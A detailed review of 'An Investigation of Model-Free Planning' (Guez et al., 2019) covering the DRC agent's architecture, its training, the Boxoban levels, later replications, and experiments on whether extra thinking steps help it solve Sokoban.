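# "An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019): the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agent and whether it plans

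## The question, and how the agent is built and trained

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked whether a neural network can learn to plan from reward alone, without being given a model of its world or a procedure for searching through possible futures. The thirteen authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019. They tested the idea mainly on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using a recurrent network they named the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

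In reinforcement learning, an agent observes, acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. A model-based agent has a model that predicts what each action will do, and a planning algorithm uses that model to look ahead. Model-free reinforcement learning uses neither. A neural network turns observations directly into an action, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

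The explicit planners of the period kept the model and the search separate. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves using the exact rules of the game. MuZero, which followed later in 2019, runs a similar search on a learned model. Other researchers built networks structured like a planning algorithm and let training determine the details. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), by Tamar and colleagues, implemented each round of value iteration, a classic method for working out how good every position is, as a convolution followed by a maximum over actions. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Weber, Racanière and colleagues used a learned model to predict one short future for each available action and fed a summary of those futures to the agent. ATreeC arranges its layers as a small search tree and passes value estimates back to the root. Guez and colleagues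 removed this planning structure too and kept only standard network components.

### Sokoban and the three signs of planning

In Sokoban, the player moves one square up, down, left or right on a grid of floor and walls with four boxes and four target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. If a wall or another box is there, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. A level ends in success when all four boxes are on targets. In the 2019 set-up, the grid is 10 by 10, the outer ring is always wall, and an episode stops after 120 steps. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

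The player can push boxes but not pull them, so many moves cannot be undone. A box in a corner is stuck there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved, although the game continues until the time limit. The rewards can also lead to subtler errors. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns 1 point immediately, even if that box then blocks the way for the other three. For this reason, Weber and colleagues, whose version of the game the 2019 paper followed, expected agents to need some form of internal simulation, as human players do.

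Guez and colleagues chose to judge whether a model-free agent plans by its behaviour rather than by definition. Under a definition that requires explicit look-ahead through a model, a deep network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly might not count as planning, however well it played. They named three properties that a planning agent should have.

- **It generalizes to new situations.** A network that merely associates positions with moves should struggle when the number of possible positions is astronomically large, whereas a planner can work out an answer for the position in front of it.
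- **It learns from little data.** The rules of chess are far simpler than a table of how good every chess position is, so an agent that has picked up something like the rules should need fewer examples.
- **It makes good use of extra thinking time.** More computation before the first move should lead to better play, above all where a wrong move is final.

A tester can measure all three without looking inside the network, so these measurements cannot rule out that a large stock of learned rules of thumb produces the same behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) later took this gap as its starting point.

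### The network, from image to action

The agent receives the board as a colour image of 80 by 80 pixels, with 8 by 8 pixels for each square, and an encoder with two convolutional layers compresses it. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and applies the same calculation at every position. The encoder's first kernel is 8 by 8 and moves four pixels at a time, and the second is 4 by 4 and moves two positions at a time. Together they shrink the image's height and width eightfold. The output, written $i_t$ for environment step $t$, is a 10 by 10 array with one cell per square of the board and 32 numbers, or channels, in each cell.

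This array goes into a stack of ConvLSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a standard recurrent unit, which carries a memory from one moment to the next and uses learned gates to control what it keeps, adds and passes on. A ConvLSTM does the same with a memory laid out like the board, and each square's memory changes according to the contents of its neighbours. The unit at layer $d$ holds a cell state $c_d$ and an output $h_d$, both of size 10 by 10 by 32. At tick $n$ it first computes four quantities of the same form, one each for the forget gate, the input gate, the output gate and the new candidate content:

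$$z_k = W_{k1} * i_t + W_{k2} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{k3} * h_{d}^{n-1} + b_k, \qquad k \in \{\text{forget}, \text{in}, \text{out}, \text{new}\}$$

The star stands for convolution with a 3 by 3 kernel. The three inputs are the encoded board, the current output of the layer below, and the layer's own output from the previous tick. The unit then updates its memory and its output:

$$c_d^{n} = \sigma(z_{\text{forget}}) \odot c_d^{n-1} + \sigma(z_{\text{in}}) \odot \tanh(z_{\text{new}})$$

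$$h_d^{n} = \sigma(z_{\text{out}}) \odot \tanh(c_d^{n})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory at a square, and an input gate near 1 writes the new content there.

The $D$ layers run in order, each with its own weights. One pass through all of them is a tick. If $s$ stands for the memories and outputs of the whole stack and $f_\theta$ for one tick, the network runs $N$ ticks on the same observation before it acts:

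$$s_t = \underbrace{f_\theta(f_\theta(\dots f_\theta}_{N \text{ times}}(s_{t-1}, i_t)\dots, i_t), i_t)$$

DRC(D,N) denotes a network with $D$ layers that makes $N$ ticks per environment step, so DRC(3,3) has three layers and makes three ticks. Every tick uses the same weights, so raising $N$ adds computation but no parameters, while raising $D$ adds both. The state $s_{t-1}$ comes from the previous environment step, so a calculation can continue from one move to the next.

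After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded board, flattens the result into a list of numbers and passes it through a hidden layer of 256 units. It then outputs a policy $\pi_t$, which assigns a probability to each action, and a value $v_t$, which estimates the discounted reward still to come.

Guez and colleagues added three smaller features to the stack.

The top-down connection feeds the top layer's output at one tick into the bottom layer at the next, providing the $h_{d-1}$ input that the bottom layer ($d=1$) would otherwise lack. Agents trained without this connection varied more from run to run and performed slightly worse by the end of training.

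Pool-and-inject takes the maximum and the mean of each channel over the whole board, mixes these numbers through a linear layer, and copies the result to every square as an extra input at the next tick. Agents without it learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. (In Bush and colleagues' version the linear layer produces a separate value for each square, a detail worth checking before anyone compares code.)

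The third feature is boundary padding. A convolution performs the same calculation at every position, so it has no direct information about where the board ends. An extra channel with ones along the border and zeros inside provides that information.

Each 3 by 3 convolution moves information by one square, because it updates a square using that square and its eight neighbours. In DRC(3,3), a signal can pass through layers 1, 2 and 3, return to layer 1 by the top-down connection, and go round twice more. It can therefore pass through nine convolutions and travel about nine squares per environment step, or slightly more counting the encoder's own reach. Without the top-down connection, the longest chain through three layers and three ticks has only five convolutions. Nine squares are enough to cross the 8 by 8 playable area in a straight line, but a route around walls can be much longer, and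 a network that traces such a route square by square would need several environment steps to finish it. Pooling reaches the entire board in a single tick but delivers only a summary. For example, pooling a channel that marked boxes could signal to every square that a box exists somewhere, but not where it is.

### Training

The DRC is trained with an actor-critic method, which uses a value estimate (the critic) to improve the policy (the actor). Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. The training objective has no term for planning or for predicting the next board.

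The training system came from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play the game in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the weights. By the time the learner processes a stretch of play, its policy $\pi$ has usually moved a few updates ahead of the policy $\mu$ that produced it. A correction called V-trace compensates for the lag. It sets the following training target for the value of a state $x_s$, using the next $n$ steps of play:

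$$v_s = V(x_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1} \gamma^{t-s} \Big(\prod_{j=s}^{t-1} c_j\Big)\, \rho_t \,\big(r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)\big)$$

The last bracket is the surprise at step $t$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the critic predicted. The weights $\rho_t$ and $c_j$ are computed from the ratio $\pi(a|x)/\mu(a|x)$, with a ceiling on each. If an actor chose a move with probability 0.5 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.25, the surprise counts half as much. The ceilings prevent a few very large ratios from dominating the update. Espeholt and colleagues showed that the ceiling on $\rho$ determines which policy's value the critic converges to, while the ceiling on $c$ affects only how fast it converges. When $\pi$ and $\mu$ agree and the ceilings are at least 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary $n$-step return.

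Guez and colleagues used 200 actors and four GPUs per learner, with batches of 32 sequences. Each unroll covered 20 environment steps, so error signals travel back through at most 20 steps, or 60 ticks in DRC(3,3). The discount $\gamma$ was 0.97, and so was $\lambda$, which further reduces the influence of later prediction errors. The Adam optimizer started at a learning rate of 0.0004, which fell to zero over 1.5 billion steps. The loss gave weight 0.5 to the critic's error and 0.01 to a bonus for keeping the policy varied, and it included small penalties on large action scores and output weights. Guez and colleagues tuned these settings on Sokoban and reused them for their other games, changing only the encoder.

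The discount of 0.97 per step reduces a reward 50 steps away to about 22% of its value. The best agents of Weber and colleagues needed around 50 steps per level, so at the start of such a level the 10 points for finishing are worth about 2.2, while a box that the agent can place immediately is worth nearly a full point. Guez and colleagues accepted slightly lower peak performance from this short horizon in exchange for steadier training.

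### Layers, ticks and memory units

DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) all perform nine ConvLSTM updates per environment step and have the same reach, so comparing them shows how best to arrange those updates. On the unfiltered Sokoban levels, the easiest grade in the released set, DRC(3,3) learned well throughout training. DRC(9,1), which stacks nine layers without repeating them, learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level. DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer nine times, did less well; it has no more parameters than DRC(1,1), the plain ConvLSTM. Guez et al. also ran DRC(2,2) and DRC(1,1), and found that networks with more capacity generally performed better.

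Bush and colleagues found a similar ordering with their own code. After 100 million steps, their DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and their DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. Repeating one layer evidently cannot replace having several different layers. The argument for using multiple ticks is that DRC(3,3) learned faster than DRC(9,1) early in training and performed reliably across the other games.

Guez and colleagues found that the agent performed almost as well when they replaced the ConvLSTM with a gated convolutional unit that has no separate cell state and half as many parameters. A still simpler unit with no gates trained unstably. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organization in Berkeley, replaced parts of a trained DRC(3,3) with their average values. Averaging the forget gate cut performance by under 3%, and averaging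 the cell state at the first tick of each step cut it by 21%. Averaging any other gate left the agent unable to solve a single level. Together, these results suggest that gating is essential and that the LSTM's long-term cell is much less important.

Removing the board-shaped layout hurt performance far more. With ordinary flat LSTMs in the same three-by-three arrangement, the agent solved 74% of test levels after a billion steps, against 99% for DRC(3,3). However, the flat network also compresses the encoded board into 200 numbers before it reaches the memory, whereas each ConvLSTM layer has 3,200 numbers of state. Some of the loss may come from this compression and some from the missing layout.

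### What a replicator should watch for

Later papers use the name DRC(3,3) for agents that differ in easily overlooked ways. FAR.AI's replication appeared in Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The table compares it with the original and with the Cambridge-led work of Bush and colleagues.

| | Guez and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Bush and colleagues |
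|---|---|---|---|
| Board as input | 80×80 image | 10×10 image, one pixel per square | 8×8 grid of symbols, outer wall removed |
| Actions | 5, including standing still | 4 | 5, including standing still |
| Reward per step | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Step limit in training | 120 | random, 91 to 120 | random, 115 to 120 |
| V-trace λ | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Environment steps of training | up to 2 billion | 2 billion | 250 million |

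The step penalty is the most important of these. Ten wasted moves cancel the reward for placing a box when the penalty is 0.1, compared with a hundred when it is 0.01. The two set-ups can be compared by the share of levels solved, but not by total reward. FAR.AI's unit also applies $\tanh$ instead of $\sigma$ at the output gate, so the gate can reverse the sign of what it passes on as well as scale it.

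The parameter counts for DRC(3,3) also differ, with 2,042,376 in the 2019 paper and 1,285,125 in the replication. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote to Guez's team, who confirmed that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the published counts are typographical errors. The counts partly support this. Going from DRC(1,1) to DRC(3,3) adds about 290,000 parameters in the 2019 paper and 298,000 in the replication, so the ConvLSTM layers are nearly the same size and the discrepancy lies elsewhere.

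Replication was still hard. FAR.AI's learning curves agree with the published ones for DRC(3,3) but not for DRC(1,1), whose performance swung widely during training. Comparisons that use DRC(1,1) as the small baseline are therefore less reliable than the results for DRC(3,3). The group also warns against normalizing the advantages, which many reinforcement-learning libraries do by default. Advantages measure how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, and they drive the policy update.

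### Are the inner repeats necessary?

In September 2026, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues re-examined the choice of depth with a cleaner design in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They removed the inner repeats, so that the network makes one pass per environment step, and varied the number of layers while holding total computation roughly fixed. Shallower networks used the saved computation for wider layers or for several ConvLSTMs side by side in each layer. They trained every configuration twice, once carrying the state from step to step and once resetting it at each step. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unfiltered test levels solved after 50 million steps, for the smallest and largest of three computing budgets. Each result is for the configuration with the best training reward at that depth.

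| Layers | Small budget, state carried | Small budget, state reset | Large budget, state carried | Large budget, state reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 3.2 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 30.5 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 59.6 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 86.1 | 74.6 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

With the state carried over, performance levelled off at two to four layers. Without it, the agents needed eight to sixteen layers, and even the best of them solved fewer levels. The effect is clearest in the single-layer rows, where agents solved 96% of levels with the carried state and under 5% without it. Sokoban shows the whole board at every step, so the agent has little need to remember what it has seen. The carried state must therefore help mainly by letting the network continue unfinished computation.

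Anokhin and colleagues found evidence of that computation using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the agent's future moves from its internal activity. At the start of a level, the probes predicted more of the upcoming moves correctly for a four-layer agent than for a two-layer one. This difference disappeared within a few steps, and the two agents solved almost the same share of levels.

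These results weaken the case for ticks but don't settle it, because no agent in the study used them. The nearest comparison is with an earlier reproduction of DRC(3,3), which solved 91.3% of levels after the same 50 million steps, about the same as the four-layer agent on the small budget. The four-layer agent had layers twice as wide, with 64 channels instead of 32.

The decline at eight and sixteen layers should also be interpreted cautiously. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that deep recurrent networks may be harder to train when error signals travel back only 20 steps. The 2019 experiments suggest that the deeper networks may also have needed more training, because DRC(9,1) lagged early but had caught up by the end of a run about twenty times as long.

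## Testing the agent on new puzzles, with many and few training levels

The first two signs of planning, generalizing to new situations and learning from little data, are both tested on levels the agent has not seen in training. This requires a large set of puzzles, strictly split between training and test. Guez and colleagues generated such a set for Sokoban and released it as Boxoban, with unfiltered, medium and hard levels.

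### The Boxoban levels

All the levels come from Weber and colleagues' random generator. The unfiltered set is the generator's output with duplicates removed, and it provides 900,000 training levels. Guez et al. used trained agents to filter levels for the other two difficulty grades.

Guez et al. selected the medium levels using a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset at every environment step. This agent solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They gave it ten attempts at each freshly generated level and kept the ones it failed every time, using 450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. To select the hard levels, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times. These levels form the hard set, which has no training portion.

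"Medium" and "hard" therefore mean difficult for a particular network at a particular point in its training. The filter can keep levels that the agent is able to solve, since an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten still has about a 35% chance of failing all ten. A network may also fail a level because the layout is unusual rather than because the solution needs a long plan.

The filtering also implies that medium levels make up less than about 5% of the unfiltered set, so an agent can do very well on unfiltered levels while failing most medium ones. In the FAR.AI replication, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections, on unfiltered levels for two billion steps. The DRC solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and the ResNet 97.9%. On medium levels, the DRC solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%. The gap may be wider on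 medium levels partly because the network used to filter them had no memory between steps. The ResNet has none either, so the medium set may contain unusually many levels that are hard for such networks.

A medium score also depends on the training set. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of medium test levels after a billion training steps on medium levels. FAR.AI's agent solved 70.4% after the same number of steps on unfiltered levels. The names of the sets need checking too. *SPO* (2024), which presents a search-based training method, lists 50,000 hard levels, but the hard set has 3,332 levels and the medium test set has 50,000.

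The 95% result for the medium filter is surprising given that the single-layer agents of Anokhin and colleagues solved under 5% of levels without a carried state. The 2019 network flattens the whole board into a fully connected layer, which can relate distant squares, whereas the 2026 network first pools the board into a summary. The 2026 agents also trained for only 50 million steps. These differences probably contributed to their low solve rate, along with the missing memory.

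### Scores on Sokoban

Guez and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on the unfiltered levels. The table gives the percentage of test levels each network solved and its published number of parameters.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 | 2.0 million |
| ResNet | 14 | 96 | 52.6 million |
| CNN (plain convolutional network) | 25 | 92 | 2.1 million |
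| I2A (Imagination-Augmented Agent) | 21 | 84 | 7.8 million |
| Flat LSTM, three by three | 5 | 74 | 2.2 million |
| ATreeC | 1 | 57 | 3.3 million |
| VIN (Value Iteration Network) | 12 | 56 | 0.06 million |

The DRC's lead is largest early in training. By the end, the ResNet and the plain CNN are close behind, and both are well ahead of the three agents with built-in planning structure.

The networks differ greatly in size, but by less than the table shows. Its figure of 52.6 million parameters for the ResNet is almost certainly a misprint, because the layers listed in the 2019 paper add up to roughly 3 million and FAR.AI's copy has 3.07 million. VIN is the outlier, with about a thirtieth of the DRC's parameters.

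The team chose the DRC's training settings on Sokoban itself, which favors the DRC, but they also tried 102 combinations of settings for VIN and averaged the best five runs, which raises VIN's reported score. They treated ATreeC similarly. For the DRC, they averaged five repeats at fixed settings. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores of VIN and ATreeC.

A mismatch with the task is more plausible in VIN's case. In Sokoban, the value of a position depends on the locations of all four boxes and the player, and VIN's map of values has no natural way to represent the dependence on the boxes. VIN's 56% is therefore weak evidence against built-in planning in general.

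In its own paper, I2A solved 90% of levels after training on an endless supply of new levels with a pretrained model of the game. In the 2019 comparison, it had a fixed training set, which it partly overfitted, and had to learn its model during the same run. The 2019 paper gives inconsistent results for I2A, 84% in the main comparison and 88% in the appendix. All three figures are well below the DRC agent's 99%, but the margin ranges from 9 to 15 points, depending on which figure is used.

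Another concern is that the DRC's memory is laid out as a grid, like the puzzle board. A push affects only neighbouring squares and works the same way everywhere on the board, which is also how a convolution operates. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) attributes the DRC's large lead over other Sokoban agents to this kind of match. The match probably explains much of the DRC's lead over the flat LSTM. It cannot explain the lead over the CNN and the ResNet, which also process the board as a grid. Unlike the DRC, those two networks carry no state from one step to the next.

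Explicit search solved more of the hard levels than the DRC did. A DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard levels in under 48 minutes. Levin Tree Search, which explores sequences of moves and uses a trained policy to decide which to try first, solved 94% in 10 hours. Its policy came from a DRC(1,1), a much smaller network than the DRC(9,1), so the search must account for most of the roughly 470 extra levels. Guez and colleagues did not give the two methods equal time, so the result does not settle which is better given the same time.

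### The other games

The gridworld is the simplest of the other tests. The agent must reach a goal on a 32 by 32 grid containing 12 to 24 square obstacles, and touching an obstacle ends the episode. VIN's built-in planning algorithm fits this problem exactly. After a million steps, VIN solved 80% of the grids, DRC(3,3) 30% and a CNN 3%. After ten million, the DRC had overtaken VIN, by 99% to 97%, and the CNN had reached 90%. VIN had about 20,000 parameters to the DRC's 4.4 million, but it was also given the player's location. These results suggest that building in a planning algorithm saves data when the algorithm's structure suits the task.

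Boxworld is more like Sokoban. Coloured keys lie locked inside boxes, each key opens one box of its own colour, and the agent must find the chain of boxes that leads to a target. A key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the level unwinnable. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%. A relational network that Zambaldi and colleagues had introduced with the game solved under 10%. Several methods eventually solved close to 100%, so the DRC's advantage here is that it learns faster.

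In MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man, the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The ghosts move partly at random, so the player can't rely on a fixed sequence of moves. The DRC learned faster than the ResNets and finished with a better score.

The five Atari games were Alien, Asteroids, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, which Guez and colleagues chose because they involve some planning. They reported the best scores then known on three of them. The DRC clearly beat flat LSTMs only on Asteroids and Up'n Down, and its curves average just two runs per game. The DRC had fewer parameters, though, with 2.9 million against up to 13.7 million for the LSTMs. Still, the benefit of a grid-shaped memory was much less consistent than in Sokoban, and the team acknowledged that they did not know when to expect it.

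### Training on fewer levels

To test how well the agent learns from little data, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 unfiltered levels and tested every agent on the same unseen levels. They measured the generalization gap, the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1).

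The test score matters as well as the gap between training and test scores, because an agent that fails on both sets of levels also has a small gap. DRC(3,3) did better on both measures at every training set size. This contradicts the usual expectation that a larger network overfits more because it can memorize more of its training examples. The pattern was much the same in Boxworld, with training sets of roughly 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels.

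Training on only 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 also lowered the agent's score on those same 1,000 levels. In supervised learning, a smaller training set is usually easier to fit because each example comes with the right answer, but a reinforcement-learning agent must first find a solution by trial and error. The larger set always includes some levels only slightly harder than those the agent can already solve, and solving those prepares it for harder ones. The smaller set has gaps in this progression, so the agent can fail to solve some levels and therefore cannot memorize their solutions.

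The two networks might also have differed because the larger one found more solutions while exploring. To check this, the team trained both to imitate an expert's moves, which removes the need to explore. On small training sets the two had similar training errors, but DRC(3,3) still predicted the expert's moves better on test levels. At least part of its advantage therefore comes from what it learns from a given set of solutions.

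DRC(3,3) is larger and uses about three times the computation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and repeated processing. FAR.AI could not reproduce DRC(1,1)'s learning curve, so some of that network's 33.5-point gap may reflect unstable training.

More importantly, an agent trained on few levels can still get a lot of experience. With the 120-step limit, a billion steps contain at least 8.3 million episodes, so an agent trained for that long on 1,000 levels attempts each level more than 8,000 times. The experiment measures how much variety the agent needs. The argument from the rules of chess is about the total amount of experience, and the scores after 20 million steps are better evidence on that point.

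### More boxes than in training

The team then took agents trained with four boxes and tested them with more boxes on boards of the same size. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and still solved over 90% of levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5% and solved under 80%. Guez and colleagues compared these losses with the 34% that I2A's designers had reported for the same change. That figure is for the original I2A, which had a pre-trained model, not the version in the 2019 comparison.

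Memorizing whole positions can't easily explain the result, because no seven-box position appears in training. The result is consistent with a network that has learned local rules for pushing a box and applies them wherever a box appears, which convolutional networks do readily. These rules could be part of a planning procedure, or they could be heuristics that work without one.

Generalization is also a less reliable sign of planning than it appears. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero, an explicit planner, on 5, 10 or 100 MiniPacman mazes and tested it on new ones. Search could compensate for small changes if the model was good enough, but it did not produce strong generalization on its own. An agent known to plan can therefore generalize poorly, usually because its model or its value estimates fail on unfamiliar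 positions. If planning is not enough for generalization, the DRC's good generalization must also depend on something else, which may be the main cause.

### Thinker and later Boxoban results

In 2019, no other agent came close to the DRC's 80% after 20 million steps. Thinker later beat it using a learned model, a network that predicts the next board and reward. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in this model. At each step it chooses a move to imagine and decides whether to continue from there or return to the current position. It learns how to use the model from the game's ordinary rewards, without a hand-coded search procedure.

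Chung and colleagues reported that Thinker solved 88% of levels after 20 million real steps and 95% after 50 million, compared with 93% for the original DRC. Thinker's figures are running averages over the latest 200 episodes, whereas the DRC's come from a separate test set. This difference matters little at 20 million steps, because the agent has seen most of the 900,000 levels at most once. The amount of computation matters more. Each real step requires 20 agent steps, so 50 million real steps require a billion agent steps, and training the model takes further computation.

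The table compares Thinker with other results on unfiltered test levels. The graph-network agent comes from *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020). It chooses among macro-actions, each made up of several elementary moves, and its step count is in elementary moves.

| Agent | Learned model | Environment steps | Levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), reproduced by Chung and colleagues | no | 50 million | 91.3 |
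| Thinker | yes | 50 million | 94.5 |
| Four-layer recurrent agent, Anokhin and colleagues | no | 50 million | 98.7 |
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | no | 250 million | 97.3 |
| Graph-network agent | no | 1 billion | 96 |
| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | no | 1 billion | 99.2 |

The 98.7%, from September 2026, is the highest of the results at 50 million steps, and it came from a model-free agent descended from the DRC. A learned model is therefore not necessary for Thinker's level of data efficiency. The newer agent's layers have 512 channels, compared with 32 in DRC(3,3). The arithmetic in a convolution grows with the square of the width, so by a rough count the newer agent does about a hundred times as much per step. Both Thinker and the newer agent use more computation to learn from less experience, Thinker by imagining moves and the newer agent by using a much wider network.

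MuZero's results make the two approaches even harder to distinguish. Hamrick and colleagues report that it solved 97% of Sokoban levels with search, and 85% when they trained it with search but let its policy network choose the moves alone at test time. They used a DRC(3,1) for the part of the model that predicts the consequences of each move.

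## Testing whether extra thinking time helps

The third sign of planning is that an agent plays better when it has more time to compute before it moves. This can be tested on a trained agent without further training. At the start of each episode, the tester forces the agent to do nothing for a few environment steps, called thinking steps. The board doesn't change, but the network keeps running on the same image and carries its state forward. The agent then plays normally, and the tester counts the levels it solves.

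DRC(3,3) runs three ticks per environment step, so five thinking steps add 15 ticks, or 45 ConvLSTM updates across its three layers. The agent runs 18 ticks before its first move instead of three. Its weights stay fixed and it receives no new information, so any improvement must come from the extra computation.

### The 2019 result

Guez and colleagues trained agents on unfiltered levels and tested them on medium ones with up to 10 thinking steps. Five networks each attempted the same 5,000 levels. The DRC agents solved about 5% more levels with thinking steps, while a fully connected LSTM did not improve. They concluded that the DRC had learned a procedure that it refines by repeating the same step, much as a planning algorithm does when it has longer to search.

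The LSTM result shows that a pause at the start doesn't help every recurrent agent. It is otherwise a weak control, because flat LSTMs play Sokoban much worse than the DRC, and this one may have had no useful calculation to continue. The choice of levels also matters. Longer computation may be unusually likely to help on the medium levels, which a memoryless network had failed to solve, while DRC(3,3) has almost no room to improve on unfiltered levels.

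### The replication

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) of FAR.AI repeated the test on 50,000 medium levels. Their DRC(3,3) has no do-nothing action, so they fed it the opening board several times before letting it move. Six thinking steps worked best, raising its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3%. This gain of 4.7 percentage points is close to the 4.5 they give for the 2019 agents. With more steps, up to the 16 they tried, success levelled off or fell slightly.

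The table compares the agent's results on each level with and without six thinking steps.

| Outcome | Share of levels (%) |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking | 6.87 |
| Solved only without thinking | 2.23 |
| Solved both ways, higher reward with thinking | 18.98 |
| Solved both ways, same reward | 50.16 |
| Solved both ways, lower reward with thinking | 5.26 |
| Failed both ways | 16.50 |

With extra thinking time, the agent solved 29% of the levels it otherwise failed and failed 3% of those it otherwise solved. Almost any change to the network's starting state might change the outcome of some borderline levels in either direction, so the net gain of 4.64 percentage points is a better measure than the 6.87% of all levels that went from failed to solved. Among levels the agent solved both with and without the extra time, thinking raised the reward more than three times as often as it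 lowered it. In one level where the reward fell, the agent started with a different box after thinking and had to walk back for the others.

The agent's gains from extra thinking time level off early, whereas a standard exhaustive search can keep going until it finds a solution. One possible reason is that the board rarely stayed unchanged for many steps in a row during training, so a long pause may put the network's memory into an unfamiliar state.

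The FAR.AI team found a similar limit on human-designed levels, many of them larger than the training boards. They tried between 2 and 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. On most collections of levels, the benefit stopped after two to four steps. But the agent needed 128 steps, or 384 extra ticks, to solve one level, and it solved another with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

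### When the effect appears in training

In FAR.AI's training run of two billion steps, extra thinking time began to help within the first 70 million. Bush and colleagues found a similarly early start in their own agent. They saved a copy every million training steps for the first 50 million and gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. During this period, the agent began to solve additional levels when given the thinking steps.

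Later in training, the benefit of extra thinking time grew on hard levels but slowly faded on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent comes to find medium levels easier and also learns to take extra time by itself when it needs to. A simpler explanation for at least part of the decline is that there were fewer failures left to fix. The agent failed 52% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 23% at the end of training, when it still failed 57% of hard levels.

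### The mistake that thinking prevents

On levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it placed its first three boxes later than it did without them. Across all levels, thinking made the agent place every box sooner, so the delay doesn't reflect a general slowdown. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues interpret the delay as the agent giving up a quick reward for a better long-term result. They also report that, on the levels where thinking turned failure into success, the agent placed the fourth box sooner after thinking. This comparison is less informative because an agent that fails a level rarely places a fourth box, and the averages leave out boxes that it never places.

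In one level that the agent solves only with extra thinking time, it fails without that time because it first pushes one box a square to the right, then turns to a second box and leaves a third with no way to reach its target. After six thinking steps, it starts with the second box, and all four boxes can reach their targets.

FAR.AI's training rewards may make such haste worthwhile on average. Six idle moves on every level would add 0.6 points in step penalties per level. The agent already solves 99.3% of unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on, so even if thinking let it solve the rest, the 10-point completion reward would add only about 0.07 points per level. Discounting adds to the loss, since a six-step delay reduces the present value of all later rewards by about 17%. Thinking can shorten some solutions, which recovers part of the loss, but a pause is much more likely to increase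 total reward if the agent takes it only on difficult levels.

Bush and colleagues designed levels to provoke this mistake. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target on the entrance square. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto the entrance target. This earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve the level, the agent must instead push the box out of the way and enter the corridor. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and recorded how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

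| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

The agent needed another thinking step for every four squares added to the corridor. This is stronger evidence than the overall success rate, because the levels differ mainly in how far the agent must look ahead. The calculation advances by about four squares per environment step, well below the limit of roughly nine set by the convolutions. This fits Taufeeque and colleagues' later work on path channels, which found that the network extends its planned routes by only a few squares per tick.

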